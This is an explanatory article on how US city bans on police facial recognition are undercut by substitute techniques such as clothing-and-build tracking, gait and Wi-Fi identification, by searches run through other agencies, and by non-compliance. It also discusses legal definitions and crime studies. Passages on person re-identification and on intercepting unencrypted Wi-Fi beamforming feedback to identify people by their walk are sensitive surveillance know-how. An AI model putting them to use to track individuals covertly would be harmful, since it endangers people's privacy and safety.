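# Substitution toward functionally equivalent techniques after a capability ban

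## How a ban on one technique can leave its function in place

Substitution after a ban happens when the same user switches from the forbidden technique to another that does much the same job. Boston barred its police from using face surveillance in 2020. After a shooting in South Boston in May 2024, the city's detectives searched camera footage for the suspect's clothing and path of flight, which helped them get an arrest warrant, according to Boston's annual surveillance report (City of Boston, 2025).

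The detectives broke no rule, and they may not have changed their habits either, since police worked from descriptions of clothing long before anyone sold face-matching software. But the ban left in place the purpose of face matching, which is to find out who someone on camera is and where he went. The same difficulty comes up whenever a rule names a means. A chemist can alter a molecule listed in a drug schedule, and when a statute on artificial intelligence (AI) names one kind of system, another kind may serve the same purpose. How much such a ban achieves depends on its wording and on how good the remaining means are.

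### One ban in three versions

Suppose a city council wants to stop its police from using software to follow people around the city. Its lawyers could draft the ban in any of these forms:

- A technique-based definition names the method, input or component: "No department shall use software that recognises a person by the face."
- A function-based definition names the job, whatever the method: "No department shall use software to identify or follow a particular person in video."
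- An output-based definition names the thing produced: "No department shall make or keep a software-generated record of a particular person's movements."

A police force might have a program that finds a red jacket in recorded video. Under the face version, the force can keep using it. Under the function version, it has to stop, even when searching for a lost child in a railway station. Under the record version, it can't compile a suspect's route through the day, but the program can still alert an officer whenever the jacket appears, as long as nobody keeps the alerts. Lawyers call a rule under-inclusive if it misses conduct it was meant to stop, and over-inclusive if it catches conduct it wasn't meant to stop. The face version is under-inclusive here, and the function version is over-inclusive if it wasn't meant to stop searches for lost children.

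Real bans can mix functional and technique-based language. The City of Boston (2020) ordinance covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person, or to capture information about one, "based on the physical characteristics of an individual's face". Most of this definition describes a function, but the closing words make it technique-based by limiting it to a single input. The council could hardly have removed only those words, because the definition would then cover any automated process that helps in "capturing information about an individual", including the city's payroll.

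A drafter can also list more inputs in a definition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, praised one definition for covering characteristics of the head and body as well as the face, without restricting ordinary film and photography. That wording would probably cover software that works from a suspect's build, but it would not cover software that works only from his jacket.

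Whether the gap matters depends on why the council acted. The preamble to Boston City Council's *Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance Technology in Boston* (2021) cites the technology's lower accuracy on African American and Asian American faces and the harm to communities already under heavy surveillance. A jacket search might avoid the errors specific to face matching, but it would not reduce the amount of surveillance and could add to it.

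### Biometric data, capabilities and general-purpose models

Many laws on identification refer to biometric data instead of faces. Here the term means data derived from a person's body or behaviour, but many jurisdictions add that the data must allow unique identification. The Tony Blair Institute's policy paper *Inferential Biometrics* (2022) quotes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The institute drops that condition and uses "biometrics" for the analysis of physiological data, excluding behaviour not directly associated with the body.

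The condition about unique identification suits systems that compare one face with a database of many (identification) or check a face or voice against a single stored record (verification), but it fits poorly with software that estimates a person's age, mood or intentions (inference). The institute's example is the polygraph, which uses readings such as blood pressure to judge whether someone is telling the truth, even though those readings can't uniquely identify a person.

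A jacket fails an earlier condition because it is not part of the body. Build is harder to classify because it is part of the body but thousands of people share it. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), makes a similar point about American laws in MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025). He says "biometric data" has no clear definition but generally means fixed traits such as faces, gait and fingerprints, and he gives body size as an example of an attribute that is hard to classify.

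A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone ever asks it to. Legislators seldom target capabilities directly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, none of them home to a developer of the most advanced models. It reports 127 prohibitions as of 30 July 2026, with 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on harmful outcomes. A regulator can test for a capability before a system is released, but can act on a use or an outcome only after someone has misused the system or done harm with it. These categories do not correspond to the three kinds of definition above, since a ban on use might name a technique, such as face matching, or a function, such as identifying strangers.

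A general-purpose model is an AI model that performs many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. This follows the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which, as quoted by Schwab and colleagues, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider puts the model on the market. Such models make it harder to choose a definition for a ban. A face-matching product has one main job, so a council that bans it knows roughly what it is giving up. A model that describes photographs uses the same ability to describe a suspect's jacket for a detective, a sofa for a shop's catalogue or a street for a blind user.

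### Degrees of equivalence

A functional equivalent is another technique that serves the same purpose well enough for the user, though it may cost more or be less accurate. Equivalence is a matter of degree, and a substitute can be worse in one respect but better in another.

Whether one technique can replace another depends on the task. A search for someone's jacket can replace face matching for following him, until he changes his clothes. It can't name him by itself because it only finds more sightings of the jacket, whereas matching his face against a gallery of booking photographs can produce a name.

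Police can close that gap with more steps and more time. In another Boston case, from May 2024, a gunman robbed a shop in Roxbury. Detectives tracked him across street cameras to a nearby business with sharper footage, then released the images to the public, and a tip identified him. Police arrested him, as they might have after a face match. But the search took staff time and relied on a witness happening to recognise him, so it was probably slower and more expensive than using a working face-matching system.

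A substitute can work in more situations than the banned technique. *Attribute-based people search in surveillance environments* (2009), a computer-vision conference paper, proposed searching footage by facial hair, eyewear and clothing colour because face recognition copes badly with changing light, turned heads and low-resolution images, all of which are normal in street video.

### Substitution, displacement and non-compliance

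A user who loses a technique can get someone else to use it for him instead of finding a new one. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) reports that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, asked neighbouring or partner agencies to run face searches for them. In New Orleans, the council restricted police use of facial recognition in 2022 to certain violent crimes, with checks by trained examiners. From 2023, officers received phone alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that ran facial recognition on 200 cameras on private property.

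In displacement to another actor, someone the ban does not bind operates the same technique. Some bans openly allow this. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) reports that Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councillor, voted for his city's ban in 2020 while complaining that it exempted software that other police departments produce or share.

An officer who runs a face search himself in a city that bans the practice is violating the ban, which is different from switching to another technique or having someone else run the search.

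These problems need different remedies. To address displacement, EFF recommends that cities forbid their agencies to acquire or use information derived from face recognition, whoever ran the search. That clause would have applied to the requests in San Francisco and Austin, but it would not cover a jacket search. Covering that requires changing the definition. A better definition would not fix non-compliance, which needs audits and penalties.

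### A small model

What a ban achieves depends on the quality of the substitute. Suppose, for example, that a user values one successful use of a function at 100. The net value of a technique is its success rate times 100, minus its cost. Technique A works 90% of the time and costs 10, so its net value is 80. Technique B works 60% of the time and costs 15, for a net value of 45, so the user chooses A.

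If a law bans A, the user switches to B and loses 35. Without B, the user would have lost the full 80, so switching avoids a little over half of that loss. The public may care more about the success rate, which falls from 90 to 60 out of every 100 attempts. The ban doesn't end the practice, but it prevents a third of the successful uses.

The result changes with B:

| Technique B | Success rate | Cost | Net value of B | Value the ban removes | Substitution |
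| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 60% | 15 | 45 | 35 | Partial |
| Cheaper | 60% | 5 | 55 | 25 | Partial |
| More accurate | 85% | 15 | 70 | 10 | Partial |
| Dearer than A but more accurate | 95% | 15 | 80 | 0 | Complete |
| Too expensive | 60% | 65 | −5 | 80 | Absent |

Substitution is complete when B leaves the user as well off as A did, partial when B is worth using but worth less than A, and absent when B is not worth using, so the user gives up. The same ban can move between these categories as technology changes. If engineers raise B's success rate from 60% to 85%, the ban loses most of its effect even if its text stays the same. If B becomes better than A, informed users will switch whether or not there is a ban.

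Users also differ in how much they want the function. For someone who values a success at 20, A is worth 8 and B is worth −3, so a ban on A makes them stop. In this example, B is worth using only for users who value a success above 25. A technique-based ban therefore tends to stop casual users but not determined ones, who are the main worry for some harms.

The same calculation applies to the other routes. If a neighbouring agency will run A for the user at a total cost of 20, that option is worth 70 to him, and he will prefer it to B. He will also prefer breaking the rule to using B if the expected penalty is below 35. A city might see very little substitution because displacement or non-compliance is easier.

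The model leaves out how a failure affects other people. It counts a failed attempt as worth nothing, but in police work a failed attempt may identify the wrong person. B fails 40 times in 100 and A fails 10, so a ban that pushes police from A to B could lead to more mistaken arrests even as it reduces correct identifications.

### What would show that a ban caused the switch

Showing that a ban caused substitution requires data on how much the same users used each technique before and after the ban, a comparison group with no ban, and a check that the substitute was not spreading anyway.

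Boston shows why identifying substitution requires data from before a ban. When the city banned facial recognition in 2020, its police were already using BriefCam, a video-analysis program, and had told the council they would not sign up for the face-analysis part of an upgrade (Connecticut Public, 2020). ACLU of Massachusetts' *What we know (and what we don't know) about BPD's surveillance camera* describes how police can still use BriefCam to track people across the whole camera network. Because they had the program before the ban, its presence today doesn't show that they adopted it as a substitute. Officers may have come to rely on it more since 2020, but the ACLU of Massachusetts complains that the department has disclosed nothing about its use of BriefCam, and wants it to publish logs of how often and why officers run it. Logs from before and after the ban would help show whether their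 reliance increased.

Camera counts and requests for footage are misleading measures of whether police have substituted another technique for a banned one. Boston police have added 395 cameras since 2020, an increase of about 50% by one group's count, but the city had been expanding its network since 2004, so the ban may not explain the increase. The most common reason for requesting footage in 2023 was a motor vehicle accident.

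The comparison group is used to account for trends that would have happened without the ban. Suppose, again with invented figures, that jacket searches rise from 100 to 400 a year in a city with a ban, and from 100 to 350 in similar cities without one. The ban then accounts for about 50 of the 300 extra searches. This holds only if searches would have risen equally in both groups without the ban, which is a strong assumption, since councils that ban face matching may be warier of surveillance in general. Displacement can also distort the comparison. If police in the ban city ask neighbouring cities to run face searches for them, the ban affects the neighbours' figures too, and those cities are no longer an unaffected baseline.

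Searches by clothing and build would probably have spread even without a ban. *Attribute-based people search in surveillance environments* made the technical case for them eleven years before Boston's ban, for reasons unrelated to law. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports at least hundreds of searches by police departments around the country on the company Flock's camera network, including one for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Departments that face no ban also have reasons to want such searches.

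A supplier's stated motive for a tool is limited evidence that customers use it in place of a banned one. Veritone's head has described the company's tool Track, which follows people by build and clothing, as a response to limits on tracking faces. But MIT Technology Review found it unclear whether police were adopting Track in places that ban facial recognition.

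## Facial recognition bans in US cities and tracking by clothing and body shape

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its departments from using facial recognition. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the policy review behind the ban to a 2009 error by an automated licence-plate reader. The reader misidentified Denise Green's Lexus as stolen, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid her $495,000, according to MIT Technology Review. Under the ordinance, departments may use plate readers with the approval of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, but they may not use facial recognition, apart from some narrow exceptions.

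### The words that tie a ban to the face

San Francisco's administrative code (2019) defines face recognition technology as any automated or partly automated process that "assists in identifying or verifying an individual based on an individual's face". The word "assists" extends the definition to software that only suggests candidates to an officer, but the definition is limited to identification or verification based on the face.

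Deleting those five words might still not extend the ban to a program such as Veritone's Track, which follows people by clothing and build. Track finds more footage of a person whom the police may not be able to name, so a city lawyer could argue that it neither identifies nor verifies anyone. Boston's 2020 ordinance would leave less room for that argument because it also covers capturing information about a person, but it too applies only to the face. San Francisco's wording became a model elsewhere. A City of Berkeley (2019) council paper quoted it that October when proposing to amend the city's own surveillance law.

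The original San Francisco ban made it unlawful to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information from it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). The ban did not apply to private companies. It proved too broad, because it covered even office phones that unlock by face. Seven months later, San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) let departments acquire and keep such products if the feature came from the manufacturer, the department needed the product for something else, and nobody used the face recognition.

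The plate-reader rule has a much wider definition. It covers software that collects or processes visual, location or other information "capable of being associated with" any person or group, and it lists voice and gait recognition as examples. It almost certainly covers Track. San Francisco's police could therefore adopt a clothing tracker, but only under a policy that the Board had approved after a public hearing. Amendments in 2024 weakened this requirement by letting the police use a new tool for up to a year before they submit a policy, and continue using it after that unless the Board votes the policy down.

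### Veritone Track

A May 2025 article by James O'Donnell in MIT Technology Review brought Track to wide notice. The user specifies body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing or accessories. The program finds people who match and can arrange the sightings into a timeline across cameras and places. The footage may come from police body cameras, drones, public YouTube videos or residents' doorbell cameras. The algorithm also uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users can't search by it.

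Veritone reported that Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors at the Department of Justice began using it in August 2024. The Departments of Homeland Security and Defense use other tools from Veritone's product range, which includes facial recognition, but the company did not specify which parts of the federal government use Track. Public bodies made up only 6% of Veritone's business but were its fastest-growing market.

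Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, said the idea for Track came from asking how the company could help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He added that Track also works where a face is hidden or out of view. In its marketing, Veritone presents the method as a more ethical way to follow suspects, without biometric identification that would reveal who they are. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* describes compliance with privacy laws as a particular selling point.

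The ACLU learned of Track from the magazine and immediately objected. Jay Stanley, one of its policy analysts, called it "a potentially authoritarian technology" and the first product he had seen that made it feasible to track particular people broadly and at scale. His colleague Nathan Wessler argued that Track would lead police to search more video, because a clothing search can use nearly all footage, while face matching gave them little reason to search footage without clear faces.

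Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, replied that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video and not a general surveillance tool. His description is compatible with the ACLU's, because a program that cuts a thousand hours of street video down to one man's appearances also produces a record of his movements. Whether that amounts to general surveillance depends on how much video an agency loads and how many people it looks for, neither of which is determined by the software's design.

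In 2025 Track worked only on recorded video, and Steelberg claimed that a live version was less than a year away. Veritone's later police products include quite different tools, such as one the California Highway Patrol uses to redact evidence before release (Police Magazine, *CHP to Accelerate Evidence Redaction & Public Records Fulfillment Through Veritone Redact*, 2026). Other companies have turned to signals even less related to the face. In August 2026 the camera company Flock was testing software that identifies people by their driving habits (Bonk, *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*, 2026).

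### Following a person without a face

Veritone calls its method "confidence-based similarity detection". The phrase fits a standard technique in computer vision called person re-identification, which recognises someone seen by one camera when he appears on another. It usually works like this:

1. A detector finds each person in each frame and draws a box around him. A tracker then joins the boxes from one frame to the next, so a man who walks past a camera becomes one sequence instead of hundreds of separate pictures.
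2. A neural network turns the picture in each box into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that describes his appearance. Engineers often train the network on sets of three pictures, two of the same person and one of somebody else. The training penalty is max(0, *d*(same) − *d*(other) + *m*), where *d* is the distance between two vectors and *m* is a fixed margin. It reaches zero once the stranger's picture is further away than the matching one by at least *m*.
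3. The user picks a picture of the suspect. The program compares its vector with all the others and ranks them by similarity. In a search by description, labels such as "red jacket" take the place of the picture.
4. The program or an officer links the best matches into a route and throws out impossible ones. If two cameras are 1,200 metres apart and the sightings are three minutes apart, the man would have had to run at nearly seven metres a second.

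A toy example shows where this fails. In it, a vector has only three numbers, which represent a red top, a heavy build and a black top. The numbers in a real network don't have such clear meanings. If every vector has length 1, the similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

| Picture | Red top | Heavy build | Black top | Similarity to the first picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
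| Suspect in a red jacket | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Slimmer stranger in a red jacket | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Suspect in a black coat | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Systems that track people by clothing and body shape can rank a stranger far above a suspect who has put on a coat. Clothes fill most of a picture of a whole person, and the face may be only a few pixels wide. Many training sets also show each person in a single outfit, so a network can score well in training by relying on clothes.

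Researchers usually report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top match is the right person. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (Gu et al., 2022) reports 100% on the PRCC image dataset when people wore the same clothes in both pictures, and 55.2% when they had changed. Later methods have narrowed the gap. But the test pictures show only 71 people, and a city has thousands of people in dark coats, so accuracy on the street is probably lower.

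The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that face matching also loses much of its accuracy on surveillance images. Over an hour or two, when few people change their clothes, a clothing search may therefore track someone about as well as a face search, or better if the person keeps their head down. Over several days, it should do much worse. But if someone wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, Wessler says police could follow them from day to day in a way that is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

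### From a route to a name

Face matching can identify a stranger because large collections of named faces already exist. *Facing the Facts*, an undergraduate economics thesis at the University of Virginia (Taliaferro, 2025), describes how Massachusetts police can send a photograph to the state's transport department, which compares it with the faces of people who hold state identity cards. The company Clearview AI sells searches of billions of images taken from social media and other websites. No one keeps a comparable database of people's clothing for Track to search, and such a database would soon be out of date.

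Police can still learn a tracked person's name by following them to a front door, a shop where they are a regular, or a parked car. Veritone has added vehicle tracking to Track, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*, and police can use a readable number plate to find the registered owner.

MacMillan (2024), reporting for the Washington Post, found documents showing that a face search had identified Tyrell Johnson as a suspect in the armed robbery of a shop in Austin, Texas. Prosecutors then pointed to his hand tattoo and to a social media video in which he wore the same clothes as the robber. Johnson, who was awaiting trial, said he was innocent.

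Vendors are also offering to add facial recognition to systems that track people without it. Kimery (2026) reported in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* that in September 2026 the company Vidizmo was advertising facial recognition for footage that police export from Flock's cameras. A San Francisco department that bought this would be breaking the city's ban, but police in a city without a ban could use Flock's system to follow a person and Vidizmo's to identify him.

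### Searches by other agencies and private cameras

Police who need a name therefore have a reason to ask someone else to run the face search. MacMillan found that San Francisco officers asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the ban, none of which produced a match. Two officers sent requests to a regional intelligence centre in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. The department's spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

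Austin's officers had more success. They received at least 13 sets of results from police in the suburb of Leander, who had access to Clearview, and some appear to have been correct matches. "That's him! Thank you very much," one officer replied. Most of the searches went through one Leander officer whose name had circulated among Austin detectives.

The drafters in both cities had foreseen this. San Francisco's ordinance and Austin's 2020 resolution each forbid using information obtained from facial recognition, a clause EFF recommends to prevent displacement. The officers who asked for searches were therefore ignoring the rule rather than using a gap in the definition, and they had little risk of being caught. MacMillan notes that investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, and that prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it.

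Unrequested results are harder to deal with. San Francisco's code lets a department use results it received unintentionally, as long as nobody asked for them and the department logs them. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said the police commonly sent "be on the lookout" notices with suspects' pictures, which other forces could run through their own software. The police department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In Austin, however, at least seven of the 13 results had no clear request behind them. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police can struggle to trace where a tip came from and to make sure nobody used face recognition to produce it.

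In New Orleans, facial recognition shifted to a private body on a much larger scale. The city banned police use of the technology in 2020. In July 2022 the council allowed it again for some criminal investigations, under conditions that the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) calls guardrails. One condition forbids using the technology as a "surveillance tool", which is closer to a function-based definition than anything in San Francisco's ban. Police could be allowed to identify one suspect from a photograph, but not to monitor the streets for everyone on a list.

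*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes the 5,000-camera network of Project NOLA, the nonprofit whose cameras sent alerts to officers' phones. The newer cameras have face recognition built in. Operators can set alerts for people on a watch list, or enter a picture and retrieve every recorded appearance of that person over the past 30 days. Project NOLA has no contract with the police. Bryan Lagarde, a former officer, owns and runs the system.

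The police department said in 2025 that it would suspend its use of the alerts, shortly before the Washington Post exposed them. Emails that the researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests show that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November of that year. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. On that reading, even a well-drafted function-based definition would fail, because the police would not perform the function themselves. The council considered a new law endorsing the arrangement but did not pass it.

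Officers have also combined face and clothing searches. One asked Project NOLA for video from before a robbery showing a man "wearing a beige cross style bag". The man was already in custody, so a face search could find him in the old footage, and the bag could help tie him to the crime.

### What the evidence supports about cause

Steelberg's explanation is good evidence that the bans influenced what Veritone built, but not all of its customers were avoiding a ban. Marketplace (2025) noted that no federal law regulates police facial recognition, so the federal prosecutors who use Track had no federal ban to avoid. More likely reasons for their interest are hidden faces or too much video to watch. Steelberg said that several current cases included evidence from Track but would not name them, so there is no way to check whether any came from a city with a ban.

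The timing is also inconclusive. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports that about 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, five more followed in 2021, and none did in 2022 or 2023. Veritone's public-sector business was still growing quickly in 2025. New bans can't explain that growth, but older ones might have contributed to it, because police couldn't switch until an alternative product was available.

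Police in some cities also had little facial recognition to replace. San Francisco's police ran a trial of it from 2013 to 2017 and were not using it when the ban passed, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. If they adopted Track today, it would take the place of a technique they might otherwise have adopted, which is a looser sense of substitution than usual. Massachusetts would be a better place to look for substitution, because Taliaferro uses public records to show that officers in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had all used the state's face search before the local bans.

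The campaigns against the bans suggest that police did not think their other tools were good enough. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that the police superintendent in New Orleans, where homicide reports had risen 67% in two years, pressed the council for repeal. Vermont narrowed its ban in 2021 to allow investigations of child sex crimes. A department with a satisfactory substitute would have had less reason to fight a ban, although police might also have wanted both tools.

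Two studies compare policing or crime before and after bans. In one, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, Kim and Joo (2025) found that clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, fell significantly after full bans. The fall was similar across racial groups and for men and women. If police had been solving those crimes with face matching, other methods did not fully replace it.

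But other changes could explain the result. Many bans passed during the pandemic and the protests after the murder of George Floyd, often along with other restrictions on the police. Austin's was part of a resolution that also limited tear gas, chokeholds, military equipment and no-knock warrants. The known face searches also produced only thirteen results in under two years, which could hardly change the clearance rate of a city the size of Austin, though police may have run many more searches before the ban.

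Taliaferro compared crime in eight Massachusetts cities that passed bans with crime in other towns in the state from 2017 to 2023. He found no significant change for most crimes. Vandalism and other property damage rose by an estimated 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 people, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 9.2. With so few cities, he could have missed a real effect. Even a firm finding of no change would be ambiguous, because crime would stay level if face matching had never deterred anyone, if police had found a substitute, or if they had kept using face matching through other agencies.

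A larger study, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and links the adoption of facial recognition to lower rates of homicide and felony violence, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. This makes it more plausible that a ban deprives the police of something useful, but a city that gives up the technology would not necessarily return to its earlier crime rate, particularly if its officers have other software by then.

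A direct test of substitution would count searches instead of crimes. San Francisco's code already requires some of the data, because departments must report publicly on how they use approved surveillance tools. One such report revealed the city's five outside face searches. If the city's police adopt a clothing tracker, these reports could show whether officers use it for suspects whose faces are visible, where face matching would have worked, or mainly for those whose faces are hidden.

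## Gait, voice and radio signals under laws that list biometric identifiers

A search by clothing stops working when the suspect changes clothes. A person's gait, voice and heartbeat last much longer, and software can recognise people by each of them. Engineers call each kind of bodily signal a modality, and a face-only ban does not cover the other modalities. Many places also have a general law on biometric data, whose reach depends on whether it uses a closed list or an open description.

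### The Illinois list and the European description

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, defines a biometric identifier as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs, written signatures and descriptions of height, weight, hair or eye colour. The act also covers "biometric information", which is anything based on an identifier and used to identify someone. This second term doesn't extend the list, because the information must be based on a listed identifier. The legislature found that the full ramifications of biometric technology "are not fully known".

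The act is weaker than a ban because it only requires private companies to get consent, and it exempts government agencies. But it gives companies a similar reason to switch techniques. Under the act, a warehouse needs workers' written consent to sign them in by fingerprint, but not by gait.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as any processed personal data about the body or behaviour that allow unique identification, and names faces and fingerprints only as examples. Article 9 forbids processing such data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A separate directive with the same definition covers police work on crime.

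| Modality | Illinois act | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gait | Not covered | Covered if the processed data can single a person out |
| Voice | Voiceprints covered, plain recordings disputed | Covered on the same condition, so a plain recording usually isn't |
| Heartbeat | Not covered | Covered on the same condition, as a physiological characteristic |
| Typing rhythm | Not covered | Covered on the same condition, as a behavioural characteristic |
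| Wi-Fi sensing | Not covered | Probably covered when a model recognises people, disputed for raw signal logs |

Voice is the only one of the five on the Illinois list, where it appears as "voiceprint". A voiceprint is a set of measurements that software extracts from speech to tell speakers apart. A call centre that keeps ordinary recordings can therefore argue that it holds no voiceprints. A caller might answer that the centre's transcription program computes them to separate the speakers.

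The European disputes are about when data "allow" identification. A router routinely handles data about how nearby bodies disturb its signal, but nobody can recognise a person from those data without a trained model, so the raw log is probably not biometric data until someone processes it with one. The regulation also sets no minimum accuracy, so a lawyer could argue either way about software that picks the right person 60% of the time.

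Bipartisan Policy Center's *Comparison of State Biometric Privacy Laws* (2021) shows that Texas law lists nearly the same biometric identifiers as Illinois law, while Washington State adds "other unique biological patterns or characteristics". A heartbeat would probably fit Washington's phrase. Typing rhythm might not, because it is more a habit than a biological pattern. California's privacy act explicitly lists both gait and keystroke patterns.

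A closed list lets a company tell whether the law applies to it. An Illinois café owner who installs a router, for example, doesn't need to ask a lawyer whether the router collects biometric identifiers.

### Recognising a walk on video

Gait recognition starts from ordinary video. Software reduces the walker in each frame to either a black-and-white silhouette or a skeleton, a stick figure joining the estimated positions of the head, hips, knees and other joints. It scales the figures to the same height, so that a person doesn't seem to grow as he nears the camera, and puts them in order. A neural network turns the sequence into a vector, and the software compares that vector with stored ones, much as a clothing tracker does with pictures.

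A silhouette contains no colour, so changing the colour of a jacket doesn't affect recognition, but a long coat does because it hides the legs. A skeleton is less sensitive to the outline of clothes, but the software has to estimate where the knees are, and its estimates are poor when the walker is small in the picture or partly behind someone else. *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) lists viewpoint, obstruction and sensor placement among the remaining weaknesses of gait recognition by camera.

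The Chinese company Watrix claims 94% accuracy for its gait software. That figure means little without the number of people the software had to choose among, since identifying one of ten office workers is far easier than identifying one resident of Chongqing. Even a good system could raise many false alarms in a crowd. If it wrongly matched one passer-by in a thousand to someone on a watch list, it would raise 50 false alarms a day in a station with 50,000 daily passengers, though perhaps only one suspect would pass through, twice a year.

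Police would also need recordings of known people walking, and they have no gait database comparable to those of driving-licence photographs. They could build one with cameras that record faces and gaits together, using face matching to identify each person, but a force under a ban on face recognition couldn't lawfully do this.

### How a Wi-Fi signal carries identity

A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver both directly and by bouncing off walls, furniture and people. The waves add up when they arrive in step and partly cancel when they arrive out of step. If the direct wave has strength 1 and the wave reflected from a walker's leg has strength 0.3, the receiver measures between 0.7 and 1.3, depending on the difference in path length. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is about 6 centimetres, so a 3-centimetre change in the reflected path is enough to take the signal from one extreme to the other.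 A swinging leg changes the path by much more than that, so the signal rises and falls several times with each step.

Routers send on many frequencies at once, and a person's body affects each one slightly differently. To correct errors, the receiver compares a known test pattern with what arrives. If *X* is the transmitted value on one frequency and *Y* the received value, the receiver estimates the channel as *H* = *Y*/*X*, ignoring noise. *H* is a complex number, so it records the change in strength and the shift in timing. Engineers call the set of these numbers channel state information. As someone walks past, the numbers change over a few seconds in a pattern that depends on the person's size, speed and manner of moving, and a neural network can learn to tell people apart by that pattern.

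Recording channel state information usually takes modified firmware, which exists for only a few network cards. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) uses beamforming feedback, which is easier to obtain. Since the fifth generation of Wi-Fi, phones and laptops have been able to send this compressed summary of the channel to the router so that the router can aim its signal at them. The feedback is unencrypted, so anyone in range with an ordinary Wi-Fi card can record it without the network password.

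The team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology recorded 197 people and obtained usable feedback data from 161 of them. Each person walked a set path normally, fast, with a backpack, carrying a crate and through a turnstile, while receivers recorded from four positions. A fairly simple neural network trained on 80% of the walks correctly identified the person in 99.5% of the rest, compared with about 0.6% for random guessing. The same kind of network was 84.3% accurate on channel state information from 170 people, so the feedback data was both easier to intercept and more effective for identifying people.

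The researchers told their volunteers that the recordings would be biometric data under Article 9 of the GDPR. This is their own reading, not a court's, but their threat model explains it. Someone could record a café's Wi-Fi on days when a regular customer carries her phone, and label the recordings with the phone's hardware address. He could then recognise her by her walk on the day she leaves the phone at home to attend a protest, singling her out even if he never learns her name.

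Identifying people this way on a public street would be much harder. The volunteers had an average age of 23, and Todt and colleagues asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts or heels. Taking part lasted up to an hour, so the training and test walks apparently came from the same visit, with the same clothes and furniture. The network also had to match each walk to one of the 161 people it was trained on, with no option for "none of these", which would nearly always be the right answer on a public street.

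*ARGUS* measures some of these gaps, using people who mostly sat, stood or lay still. In a 3 by 4 metre room, with the equipment about a metre away, the software identified the right person out of 154 78.9% of the time from six seconds of signal and 84.9% of the time from a minute. Bhatia and colleagues then retrained it without 31 of those people and tested it on them as strangers. Given one stranger and one enrolled person, it assigned higher confidence to the enrolled person only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

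A test on another dataset, with six enrolled people, measured the effect of moving to a new room. In familiar rooms, the software was right about all six in roughly 95% of recordings. In a new room, the figure fell to between 14% and 28%. Adding 376 training recordings from that room raised it to between 82% and 93%. An operator would need labelled recordings from each new place, which is feasible for an office but hardly for a city.

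When the software misidentified someone from a six-second sample in the 154-person test, it chose a person with an adjacent participant number 62% of the time, against about 1% by chance. People with adjacent numbers may have resembled each other, but they may also have come in on the same day. In that case the software was partly recognising the session, and its accuracy at identifying people would be lower than it appears.

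### Heartbeats, typing and voices

A heartbeat makes the skin move slightly, and a laser can measure that movement from the reflected light. In 2019 the Pentagon released information about a system that identifies people this way. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the Department of Defense as exploring laser identification at around 200 metres, for possible use without the target's knowledge. The laser has to stay on one person, so the method suits watching a known target better than scanning a crowd.

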